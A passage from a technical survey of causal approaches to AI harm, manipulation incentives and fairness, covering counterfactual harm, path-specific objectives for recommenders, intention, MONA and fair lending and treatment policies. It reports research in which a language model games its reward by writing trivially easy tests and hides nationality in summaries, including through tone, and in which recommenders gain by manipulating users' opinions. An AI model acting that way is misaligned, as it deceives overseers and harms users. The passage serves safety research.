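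Richens and colleagues also argue that the rival definition counts people as causing harm they could not have prevented. In their example, a soldier is drowning. One sniper will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays put, and the second sniper shoots the soldier. The rival definition holds fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

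The rival definition also inherits the long search that Halpern's definition requires, so it could not handle a continuous choice, such as a drug dose, without approximation.

The philosopher Ben Bradley, quoted by Beckers and colleagues, concluded from such disputes that we should replace the notion of harm with less problematic ones. An engineer can partly follow this advice by stating exactly which comparison an agent must make, without claiming that this comparison captures everything people mean by harm.

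### Why outcome data cannot reveal harm

Richens and colleagues prove that no reward defined without counterfactuals, such as one that penalizes deaths more heavily after treatment 2, works in every environment. They call an objective *factual* if it is the average of some score J(a, x, y) that depends only on the action, the context and the outcome. Ordinary rewards and costs are factual. An action is *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

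The theorem assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that, in some context, the person's preferences depend on outcomes as well as actions. This second condition requires a default action and two others such that the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of any other. Under these assumptions, for any factual objective, some change in how actions produce outcomes makes the objective favour a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains. By contrast, an agent that maximizes expected harm-penalized utility never selects a strictly harmful action if λ is positive.

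The proof constructs environments that produce the same outcome data but different amounts of harm. Suppose treatment 1 changes so that it harms 10% of patients, while both treatments still give 80% survival. In one environment, everyone who is allergic to treatment 2 would have survived untreated, so treatment 2 harms 20% of patients. In another, all of them would have died untreated, so it harms nobody. Each treatment's score under any factual objective is the same in both environments. Maximising the objective therefore leads to the more harmful choice in the second environment if treatment 1 scores higher, and in the first if treatment 2 does.

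This result shows that a bad shift exists but does not show that one is likely. The proof compares only particular pairs of options, so it does not rule out an objective that always selects the default action. That action causes no harm by definition, but it also brings no improvement.

A harm-averse agent has the same difficulty unless it knows the causal model of the new environment. It could not learn which of the two worlds it was in by retraining on outcomes. It would need other information, such as which patients are allergic and whether they tend to be robust. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on harm when the model is unknown. The share of patients who die after treatment but would have lived without it cannot exceed either the share who die after treatment or the share who live without it. This bound is 20% for both treatments, so an agent that relied on it would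 be cautious but could not tell the treatments apart.

### A drug dose with less harm

Richens and colleagues applied their method to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a model fitted to data from randomized trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, and the default is a dose of zero. Average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A patient could reduce the expected harm by 90% by giving up 2% of the average improvement.

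The expected harm that falls by 90% is very small to begin with. With the model's published parameters, a dose of 19.3 mg improves symptoms by an average of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. Only about 0.4% of patients would have worse symptoms than without the drug. The calculation also leaves out side effects, which may matter more to patients when choosing a dose. The result is therefore better evidence that the method is workable than that doctors should prescribe lower doses.

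The harm figure also depends on the assumption, similar to the one in the rover example, that each patient's noise would have been the same without the drug. The trials cannot test this. If the noise could have been different, more patients might have done better untreated.

### Harm rates and the correlation nobody can observe

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend harm aversion to sequences of decisions and make this assumption adjustable. They define the *harm rate* of action a in state x, relative to a reference action a′, as

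HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x),

where Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outcomes that the same person would have under each action. The harm rate counts how many people end up worse off, while a related measure, the *harm value*, also counts by how much.

In their opening example, four patients receive surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery has the higher total outcome at both steps, but each time it leaves two patients worse off than medication would. Surgery at both steps gives a total outcome of 30 and an average harm rate of 1/2. Switching to medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to 1/4.

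The method learns from past records in two stages:

1. *Adjust the outcomes.* Estimate the mean and spread of the outcome for each action in each state, and use them to estimate the harm rate. Subtract β times the harm rate from each recorded outcome, where β sets the strength of the penalty.
2. *Learn a policy.* Apply fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action. In each round, it fits these values to the adjusted outcome plus the discounted value of the best next action.

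For a suitable β, this gives the same policy as maximizing the outcome subject to a limit on the total harm rate, so it resembles a constrained MDP with harm as the cost.

Estimating the harm rate requires an assumption about how a person's two outcomes are related. Li and colleagues assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, which gives

HR = Φ( (r′ − r) / √(s² + s′² − 2ρss′) ).

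Here r and s are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under action a, r′ and s′ are those under the reference action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Data can reveal the means and standard deviations but not ρ. Suppose an action raises the average outcome by 1 point and the standard deviation is 2 points under both actions. The same data are then compatible with all of these harm rates:

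| Correlation ρ | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 0% |

With ρ = 1, the action helps everyone by exactly 1 point. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several values of ρ to see whether the conclusions hold. Their guarantees on the learned policy's outcome and harm assume that the estimated harm rate is close to the true one, and more data will not correct an estimate based on the wrong ρ.

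They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with monthly measurements over five years and four drug combinations. The table shows the results for β = 5. A higher outcome is better.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Ignores harm | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Penalizes harm, ρ = 0 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| Penalizes harm, ρ = 0.5 | 5.09 | 10.9% |
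| Penalizes harm, ρ = 1 | 5.25 | 11.3% |

Penalizing harm reduced the harm rate by 58% to 70% and the outcome by 13% to 16%. The direction of the result did not depend on ρ. But the reported harm rate of the policy that ignores harm is 26.8% for every ρ, although the formula for the harm rate depends on ρ. This suggests that ρ varied when the policies were trained but not when they were scored. If so, the check shows that the method learns similar policies under different assumptions about ρ, but the true harm rates remain uncertain. None of the tested correlations was negative, though a negative correlation could arise if the patients who respond best to one drug respond worst to another.

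A stronger penalty does not always reduce harm. In a simulation where Li and colleagues could compute both outcomes for each person, raising the penalty strength β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the average harm from 0.070 to 0.043, but also lowered the outcome from 2.26 to 1.71. Raising β to 0.9 left the harm at 0.043 and lowered the outcome to 0.98, which was worse than choosing actions at random.

The harm rate also covers only the immediate outcome of each action. A drug that helps this month but leaves the patient worse off next month would count as harmless. Including delayed harm would require counterfactuals over many steps, which are even harder to determine.

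### When decision support makes an expert worse

An AI system can also harm people by misleading the expert who makes decisions about them. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that narrow down the possible answers. For example, a system might show a doctor three of 16 possible diagnoses and require the doctor to choose one. Such a system can raise average accuracy, but it causes harm when the expert is wrong with it and would have been right without it.

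Measuring this normally requires a counterfactual. Straitouri and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming *counterfactual monotonicity*, which means that an expert who would find the right answer in a longer list would also find it in a shorter list that still contains it. Harm can then occur only when the list leaves out the right answer. The average harm is therefore the share of cases in which the expert would be right without the system but the system would have removed the right answer. One can compute this from decisions experts made alone, without exposing anyone to the system.

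No experiment can confirm this assumption for individual decisions. A weaker version can be tested, which requires only that experts' success rates be at least as high with the shorter list. Under this version, the average harm can only be placed within a range. The lower end is the share given above, and the upper end adds the share of cases in which the expert is wrong without the list but the list contains the right answer. Straitouri and colleagues found that this range is often wide.

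To keep the average harm below a limit α, they adjust how readily the system drops answers. They take n past cases with known answers, count the k cases in which a given setting would have caused harm, and accept the setting if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the next, unseen case. With 1,000 past cases and a limit of 1%, a setting is acceptable only if it causes harm in at most nine of them. The guarantee holds on average if counterfactual monotonicity is true and new cases resemble the old ones.

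The experiments used data from people identifying noisy images from 16 categories, including 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used a system that could remove some of the answer options. Every setting that removed any options caused some harm. A 1% limit on harm ruled out the most accurate settings, so an operator would have to accept either lower accuracy or more harm. The settings the method accepted usually stayed within the limit, but it also rejected some safe ones, especially when it had few past cases. The study covers only one kind of image task and treats all mistakes as equally serious, which would be wrong for medical diagnosis.

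### Adding up harm across people

A 1% limit on average harm does not determine who bears it. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The total harm is the same, but most people would object more if all 1,000 came from one poor minority than if they were chosen at random.

The distribution of risk also matters when only one person will be harmed. People tend to find it worse to single out a victim than to give everyone a small chance of being the victim, although the expected harm is the same. Beckers and colleagues discuss a proposal to replace each person's probability of harm, p, with a weight w(p) before adding up the harm across people. Choosing the weights is difficult because people sometimes ignore small probabilities and sometimes exaggerate them. If w doubled small probabilities and left certainty at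 1, a lottery that harmed one of 1,000 people would count as twice as bad as choosing the victim in advance. If w set small probabilities to 0, the lottery would count as harmless, even though it is certain to harm someone.

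## Removing the incentive to influence protected variables

Penalizing harm requires a utility function that ranks outcomes for the person affected, and sometimes nobody can write one. For example, a system that recommends news and videos may get more clicks if its users' political opinions become more predictable. Its designers cannot reward it for promoting the right opinions, because they cannot say which opinions users should hold. They can instead try to ensure that the system gains nothing by changing users' opinions.

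Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate influence. One example is the price of an asset, which the law may forbid an agent to manipulate. The program that computes the agent's reward is also delicate, because an agent that rewrote it could delete the penalty for rewriting it. Leaving a delicate variable out of the reward is not enough to remove the incentive to influence it if the variable affects something the reward includes, as users' opinions affect what they click.

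### Finding the incentive in a graph

A designer can look for such an incentive in a causal influence diagram, the kind of graph with decision, utility and chance nodes that Richens and Everitt used in their theorems. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent observes before it acts. A *structural causal influence model* adds an equation for every node except the decision nodes, whose values the agent's policy determines.

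*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has when it can influence its utility by way of a variable X. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, state the condition in full. For every optimal policy, there must be some situation s that can occur and some alternative action d for which

E[U_{X_d} | s] ≠ E[U | s].

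Here U is the utility under the policy, and U_{X_d} is the utility if X took the value it would have had under d while the agent still took its usual action. For example, the rover's best action on a wet floor is to drive slowly, with an expected payoff of −1 (a 10% chance of losing 10 units). If it drove slowly but slipped as often as a fast rover, its expected payoff would be −5. The rover therefore has a control incentive on slips. It has no control incentive on the floor, even though it would earn more if every floor were dry, because its speed does not affect the floor.

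A control incentive on X is possible only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is such a path, some set of equations for that graph produces the incentive, but the actual equations may not. In the recommender's graph, arrows run from the recommendation to the user's opinions and from there to later clicks, so the incentive is possible.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that this analysis identifies an agent's incentives without changing them. To remove the incentive, a designer has to break the path. One proposal in *Agent Incentives* is to learn a model of the user's tastes, freeze it, and reward the recommender according to the frozen model, so that the recommender gets no reward for changing the user's real tastes.

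### Effects along chosen arrows

Farquhar and colleagues generalize this idea with path-specific effects, which Pearl defined in 2001. A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that travels along chosen arrows of the causal graph. Fairness researchers use the same definition to separate permitted from forbidden influences on a decision. To compute the effect of action a on an outcome Y, relative to a default action ā:

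1. Fix the noise terms and compute every variable under ā.
2. Compute every variable again under a, but replace each equation with

   X_i := f_i(parents along chosen arrows, default values of the other parents, U_i),

   where the default values come from step 1.
3. Subtract the value of Y in step 1 from its value in step 2.

On a wet floor, the rover drives slowly by default. Driving fast gains 1 unit but adds 4 units of expected loss from slipping, so its total effect on the payoff is −3. If the chosen arrows exclude the one from speed to slip, the calculation treats slipping as it would have been at the slow speed, and the path-specific effect is +1.

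The *path-specific objective* tells the agent to maximize an effect of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues split the state of an MDP into a delicate part, Z, and the rest, S. They remove every arrow that leads from the current or later actions, or from S, into later values of Z. Up to a constant, the score of action a is then

E[U_{a, Z_ā}],

the expected utility if the agent takes a but Z follows the course it would have taken under ā. The calculation also assumes a policy for the agent's later actions. No directed path leads from the action to Z in the altered graph, so an agent that is optimal for this objective has no control incentive on Z.

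### A recommender with two steps

Suppose a recommender shows a user two items in sequence and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The user starts as a moderate, who clicks on mixed news with probability 0.6 and on a partisan video with probability 0.4. Seeing the partisan video first turns the user into a partisan, who clicks on mixed news with probability 0.3 and on partisan videos with probability 0.9. At the second step, the recommender shows whichever item the user is more likely to click. The default action is to show mixed news.

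| First item | Expected clicks, step 1 | Expected clicks, step 2 | Ordinary score | Step 2 with default tastes | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed news | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Partisan video | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Under the ordinary objective, the recommender shows the partisan video because changing the user's tastes leads to enough later clicks to make up for those lost at the first step. The path-specific objective doesn't count clicks gained through that change, so the recommender shows mixed news.

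The recommender can still respond to tastes that change for other reasons. If an election campaign made the user a partisan between the two steps, the recommender would show the partisan video second. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route, which is worth 10, and the long route is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to take the short route, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route. But if the second agent makes random moves 10% of the time and pushes the person in by accident, it takes the short route. It has no reason to pull the person out, because the objective removes incentives for good influence on Z along with the bad.

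### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in a recommender simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published in 2020. A population of small neural networks recommends ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This selection favors networks whose users have developed more predictable tastes.

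The researchers treated users' tastes as delicate but their loyalty as acceptable to influence. They changed the score used for selection so that it no longer depended on how the network had altered users' tastes. They tried three substitutes for the real tastes: the tastes users started with, the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, and tastes generated by a rule that slowly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite topic.

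Over 100 repetitions, all three versions slowed the drift in tastes by similar amounts, with the random-recommendation version doing marginally better. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, which changes their tastes in this simulation whether or not the recommender gains from it. The experiment is good evidence that the method removes the part of the drift that selection causes, but it cannot show how large that part is on a real platform.

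### Influence without an incentive

The path-specific objective is safe only if Z is also *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to damage it by accident. The rover's slips are not stable. If its designers treated slips as delicate, with slow driving as the default, fast driving would score 1 unit more than slow driving on every floor, so the rover would always drive fast and slip on 14% of trips.

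The two-step recommender has the same weakness. Suppose a moderate user would click on the partisan video with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4. The path-specific objective would then favour showing it first, because that yields 0.1 more expected clicks at that step, and the user would become a partisan as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues raise this possibility with the example of a user who is most interested in the content that would radicalize them. They note that one example can show that a system is unstable, but that stability is hard to prove.

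How stable opinions are depends partly on the users. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who use a platform less when their opinions drift. If everyone else is passive, such a person limits the drift better than someone whose level of use is fixed. This is a mathematical result about a model, and the strategy helps only users who notice the drift.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object to scoring actions by a person's initial preferences, which is close to the frozen model of tastes. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that turn him into a believer. Each showing is worth −100 to Bob as he originally was and 100 to Bob as a believer. A system that maximizes his satisfaction, scored by his preferences at each moment, accepts the first loss and keeps showing him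 the theories. Scoring by initial preferences prevents this if Bob starts as a non-believer. If he starts as a believer, the best policy under this scoring is to keep showing him the theories, even though he would return to his original views if the system stopped.

Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". The system's score uses Bob's initial preferences whatever he believes later, so the system gains nothing from his continued belief, and this is another side effect. They compare eight objectives a system could have when people's preferences can change, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often favours doing nothing.

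### Penalties and caps

Another approach is to penalize changes to the environment whatever their purpose. In the original two-step example, a penalty of more than 0.1 clicks for changing the user's tastes would make mixed news the better choice. In the version where moderates click on partisan videos with probability 0.7, a penalty of more than 0.4 clicks would keep the recommender to mixed news at both steps, whereas the path-specific objective would not. But the designer has to decide how to measure a change in tastes and how large the penalty should be, and the agent will still change the user's tastes if the gain exceeds the penalty. A penalty can also discourage harmless changes, such as a user developing an interest in gardening. A designer could use the path-specific objective to remove the gain from manipulation and add a smaller penalty to limit side effects.

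A cap limits the agent's influence, but a cap that leaves room for more influence does not remove the incentive to build it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that gains influence as a user comes to rely on it. Even without a cap, the adviser eventually stops building reliance, but it stops later the more weight it gives to the future. On a scale where 1 is the influence of an agent that acts directly, the adviser's influence levels off at 1/3 when that weight is 0.6 and at 8/9 when it is 0.9.

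### What the calculation requires

Experiments generally cannot identify the path-specific effect over more than one step. Suppose the first recommendation changes a user's loyalty, which affects both later clicks and later tastes. To compute the score, we must calculate clicks from the user's loyalty under the chosen action and tastes from the same user's loyalty under the default action. No experiment can observe both for one user. A simulator can run both versions with the same noise, but the answer then depends on the simulator's equations, as with the counterfactual replays described earlier.

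Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a poor estimate of Z_ā removes the control incentive, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. An error may make the agent choose worse recommendations, but it gives the agent no reason to change tastes.

The default action can matter even when the estimate is accurate. Suppose the recommender in the original example can also begin by offering a partisan channel, which earns nothing at first but turns the user into a partisan. At the second step, a partisan with the channel clicks twice, while a moderate ignores it. With mixed news as the default, the offer scores 0.6 and the recommender rejects it. If the default is the partisan video, perhaps because an older system usually showed it, the recommender scores every action as if the user will be a partisan. The offer then scores 2, mixed news 1.5 and the partisan video 1.3,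 so the recommender makes the offer and radicalizes the user.

There may also be no neutral default. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people form preferences partly through the tools they use, and argue that systems that structure interaction are never neutral. They propose governing how AI systems influence preferences over time, for instance by asking whether people endorse the changes on reflection.

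Finally, the designer has to draw the graph, decide which variables are delicate, and observe those variables at least partly. Beliefs are difficult to observe. If the designer protects political opinions but treats anger as an ordinary variable, the recommender can still gain by making users angry.

### When does an agent intend an outcome?

The distinction between means and side effects also appears in definitions of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) says that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. He intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He does not intend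 to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

The full definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂ and requires that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U with the outcomes Y fixed as they would be under π],

where Y is a minimal set of outcomes, so that irrelevant side effects do not count. In the original two-step example, showing the partisan video first earns 1.3. If mixed news were also certain to make the user a partisan, it would earn 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The ordinary recommender therefore intends to change the user's tastes.

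Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as the control incentive. Their definition corrects an earlier one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent could intend things it cannot influence. For example, if a recommender earned the most when users fell asleep with the app running, the earlier definition would imply that it intended them to fall asleep, even if it could not influence whether they did.

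The definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. *Indirect intent* also includes side effects that are almost certain. A recommender that is sure to radicalize users as a side effect would lack direct intent but could still have indirect intent. Removing the control incentive therefore may not settle who is responsible.

Another way to test for intention is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. An agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far end of the level, kept heading for the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent. Collecting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The test can mislead when the guarantee also gives the agent new information. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added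 that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the danger.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the analysis of control incentives to the training of language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. Their method instead chooses the action that maximizes

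r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. They prove that the agent then has a control incentive on the current state and rewards but not on any later ones. The method therefore cuts every path through the future, whereas a path-specific objective cuts only those through Z. A recommender trained this way would invest in users' loyalty only if the overseer approved.

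In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests and another when the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its programs scored highly on these tests but badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA training offered the same rewards, but the model's measured reward was lower and its programs were better. The result held across ten training runs, but the task had only two steps and the researchers designed it to make this kind of cheating possible.

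A second experiment showed how the incentive can return. A model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected them. The data favoured some nationalities, and under ordinary training the model learned to encode nationality in the summary. Under MONA it did not. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision, the model again conveyed nationality, this time through the summary's tone. Approval now depended on the action's actual consequences, which restored the causal path that MONA had removed.

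MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or misleading the overseer who approves the agent's actions. It also removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model could still plan to cheat over several steps for other reasons. It may also prevent the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand. For these reasons, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

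Other recent work applies the same ideas to people who supervise agents and to the agents' own reports. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats a person's power to override an agent as a decision node on which the agent may have a control incentive. It cites two designs that remove the related incentive to tamper with rewards: judging future outcomes by the current reward function, or by the one that would have existed without the agent's influence. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) protects a language model's answers from user pressure by tying each answer to the one the model would have given without the pressure, while still letting it respond to real evidence. Training a model only to resist pressure almost eliminated its response to evidence.

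## Fairness constraints on decisions

Path-specific calculations can also keep a person's race, sex or other *protected attribute* from influencing an agent's decision about that person. If a lending program refuses more applicants from one group than from another, its designers need to know how group membership led to those refusals.

Statistical fairness rules cannot distinguish between different causes of the same disparity. *Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in every group, and *equality of opportunity* requires the same approval rate among people who would repay. Both depend only on how often each combination of group, decision and repayment occurs. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. The second group may have more debt, or the lender's program may penalise applicants from the neighbourhoods where that group lives. Both explanations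 can fit the same table of groups, decisions and repayments, so each rule gives the same result in either case.

A program can treat people unfairly even when the protected attribute is hidden from it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges them without using their race. In a linear model, adding race removes the overcharge, because the insurer can then allow for the part of the colour preference that is linked to race rather than aggression.

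### Two causal definitions

A decision is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. For a decision Ŷ, a protected attribute A and other recorded features X, Kusner and colleagues require that

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every other group a′. The subscript A←a′ means that the person's group is changed to a′ while their noise terms stay the same. Everything that depends on the group changes too. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) illustrates this with a loan applicant whose income would probably be different if their gender were, because gender influences job opportunities.

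*Path-specific fairness* forbids only some of the routes from group to decision. The two definitions can disagree, as a lender with the following causal model would find:

- Income (in thousands) := 40 + U_income in group A, and 30 + U_income in group B.
- Neighbourhood rating := 6 + U_area in group A, and 4 + U_area in group B.

An applicant from group B has an income of 36 and a neighbourhood rating of 4, so U_income is 6 and U_area is 0. In group A, the same person would have had an income of 46 and a rating of 6. Suppose the lender accepts income as a legitimate basis for decisions, but forbids the group from affecting them directly or through the neighbourhood rating. The path-specific comparison then changes the group and the rating but leaves the income at 36.

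| The lender approves if | Actual decision | Decision if all routes change | Decision if only forbidden routes change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income + 5 × rating is at least 60 | Refuse (56) | Approve (76) | Approve (66) |
| Income is at least 40 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Income is at least the average for the applicant's group | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

The first rule violates both definitions. The second is path-specifically fair but not counterfactually fair, because the applicant would have earned enough in group A. The third is counterfactually fair, but it violates path-specific fairness because it uses the group directly. To choose between the last two, the lender has to decide whether applicants should bear the consequences of the income gap.

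### Enforcing the constraint

Kusner and colleagues prove that a rule is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. They describe three ways to find such variables, which need increasingly strong assumptions:

1. Use only recorded features that the attribute does not affect. Often there are few or none.
2. Assume a hidden variable, such as a student's knowledge, that affects the recorded features but does not depend on the attribute. Infer its distribution for each person.
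3. Assume that each feature is a prediction from the attribute plus a noise term. Subtract the prediction and use what remains.

In each case, one trains an ordinary predictor on the resulting variables. The lender's third rule uses the third method, since comparing an income with the group's average is the same as checking whether U_income is at least 0. When a new person applies, the program infers their noise terms and uses them to make the decision. It therefore needs the person's group as an input to remove the group's influence.

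Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex affected both, which ruled out the first method. The prediction error was 0.873 with all the data and 0.894 without race and sex. It was 0.929 with the second method and 0.918 with the third, about 6% and 5% higher than with all the data. They believe the first-year grades are themselves biased, so part of this increase may arise because the predictions no longer reproduce that bias.

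For path-specific fairness, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes subtracting the forbidden effect from an ordinary prediction. It also suggests building a predictor around hidden variables inferred from features known to be fair. Even a feature on a permitted route can be unsafe to use. For example, if living in a poorly rated neighbourhood also reduced people's incomes, income would carry part of the forbidden effect. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) argues that a predictor has to disregard the individual-specific information in every such variable.

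Kusner and colleagues prefer a counterfactual definition of fairness, even though data cannot confirm counterfactuals. Experiments could check a rule that requires equal average approval rates under do(A = a) and do(A = a′), but a program could satisfy that rule while discriminating against half of the people in a group and in favour of the other half.

### When decisions repeat

A lender that makes loan decisions every year also affects its future pool of applicants. Suppose a loan raises the borrower's income by 3 the following year. Under the rule that requires an income of 40, the lender refuses the applicant from group B, whose income stays at 36. If the same person had been in group A, their income would have risen from 46 to 49. The lender's decision has therefore widened the gap from 10 to 13.

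*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends counterfactual fairness to an MDP in which group membership affects every state and reward. At each step, the agent must choose as it would have if the person had belonged to another group and *received the same past actions*. After the refusal, the lender would compare an income of 36 with one of 46. It would have to treat the two alike from then on, but would not have to make up for the 3 that the applicant lost. Wang and colleagues fix the past actions because otherwise the definition would depend on the policy that chose them. They also describe a stricter version, which would require correcting for past unfair decisions and would reduce the achievable reward.

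Their method prepares the training data in four steps:

1. Learn to predict the average next state and reward from the current state, the action and the group.
2. Estimate each person's first state in every other group by adding the difference between the group averages.
3. For each later step, take the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. Add it to the prediction for the other group, starting from the person's estimated previous state in that group.
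4. Train the agent on the list of each person's states in all groups, with the reward averaged over the groups.

During use, the agent has to store these estimated states because each one depends on the previous one. Wang and colleagues prove that if the environment's rules don't change, the best policy of this kind needs only the current list of states, not the whole history.

The third step assumes that noise is added to the prediction. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, replace this with a weaker assumption, that a higher noise value always gives a higher outcome. They match people by rank, so someone at the 84th percentile in one group is placed at the 84th percentile in the other. Suppose incomes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 6 in group B and 9 in group A. The applicant, who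 is one standard deviation above the average for group B, would then have earned 49 in group A, instead of the 46 estimated with additive noise.

Both teams applied their methods to PowerED, a 12-week programme to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, an agent chose whether each patient would get a short automated call, a longer one or a live call with a counsellor. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, partly for cultural reasons, so an agent that relies on reported pain could give them too few live calls. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for 207 patients. The middle columns give the percentage of decisions that would have changed if the patient had belonged to another group.

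| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age | Estimated total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the protected attribute | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% | 57.3–57.5 |
| Leaves it out | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% | 57.4–57.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 14% | 18% | 7% | 10% | 57.2–57.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 57.3–57.4 |
| Random choice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.9–57.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from leaving out the attribute, and the newer method clearly improves fairness further for education and ethnicity. Even random choices scored almost as well as the best policy, so it is hard to tell from the rewards how much performance is lost by making decisions fairer. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the unfairness figures from counterfactuals estimated with their own method, which may bias the figures in its favour. Wang and colleagues analysed the same programme with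 a different model for generating counterfactuals, and found their method fairer than leaving the attribute out for all four attributes. In the table, their method is slightly less fair for ethnicity and sex.

### Fairness shields

The shield in *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) enforces a statistical rule without a causal model. Like the shields described earlier, it can override another program's decisions. It receives each applicant's group, the program's recommendation and the cost of changing that recommendation. It guarantees that the gap between the groups is within a limit after a set number of decisions, while keeping the expected cost of the changes as low as possible.

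Suppose a lender receives ten applications from each group and allows a gap of at most 20 percentage points in approval rates. If the program recommends approving seven people from group A and four from group B, the shield has to change at least one decision. It must do so without knowing who will apply later, so it works backwards from the end. The cost v of a complete sequence is 0 if the gap is within the limit and infinite otherwise. For a shorter sequence,

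v = Σ θ(x) × min(v if the recommendation stands, c + v if the shield changes it),

where θ(x) is the probability that the next case is x, and c is the cost of changing that recommendation. The calculation needs only the number of applicants and approvals in each group, so it remains manageable for longer sequences.

The guarantee holds for every sequence of decisions, whereas most other methods are fair only on average. It also holds if the estimate of θ is wrong, although the shield may then interfere with decisions more than necessary. In tests on standard datasets, Cano and colleagues found that the programs lost little usefulness in most cases, and that the loss grew as the limit became stricter.

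But the shield does not account for why the approval rates differ. It would close a gap caused by debt in the same way as one caused by neighbourhood ratings. An applicant could still be refused because of their neighbourhood while the shield approved someone else from the same group to balance the approval rates.

### Are causally fair policies worse for everyone?

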